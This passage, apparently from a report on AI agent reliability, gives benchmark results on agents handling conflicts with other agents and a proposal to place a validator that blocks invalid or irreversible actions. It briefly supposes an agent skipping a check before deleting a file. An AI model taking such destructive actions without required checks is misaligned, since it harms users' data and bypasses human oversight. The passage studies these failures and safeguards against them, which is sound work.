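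Agents also have trouble when others are changing the same environment. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested them on computer tasks that involve conflicts between agents. Claude Opus 5 passed 25 per cent of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.5 per cent. Their average scores were 64 and 63 per cent, so they often did much of a task without meeting every requirement. Partial success may be useful for a report that someone will review, but it may be worse than doing nothing if the agent skips a check before deleting a file.

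Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest placing a validator between the agent and the world to block invalid actions. In their tests, this would have turned every fatal invalid action into an error message, although they don't know whether the agents would then have recovered. The validator needs a model of what each action requires, which fits on a page for moving blocks. For a computer with email, shared files and a web browser, engineers can at least identify the irreversible actions and require a check before each one.
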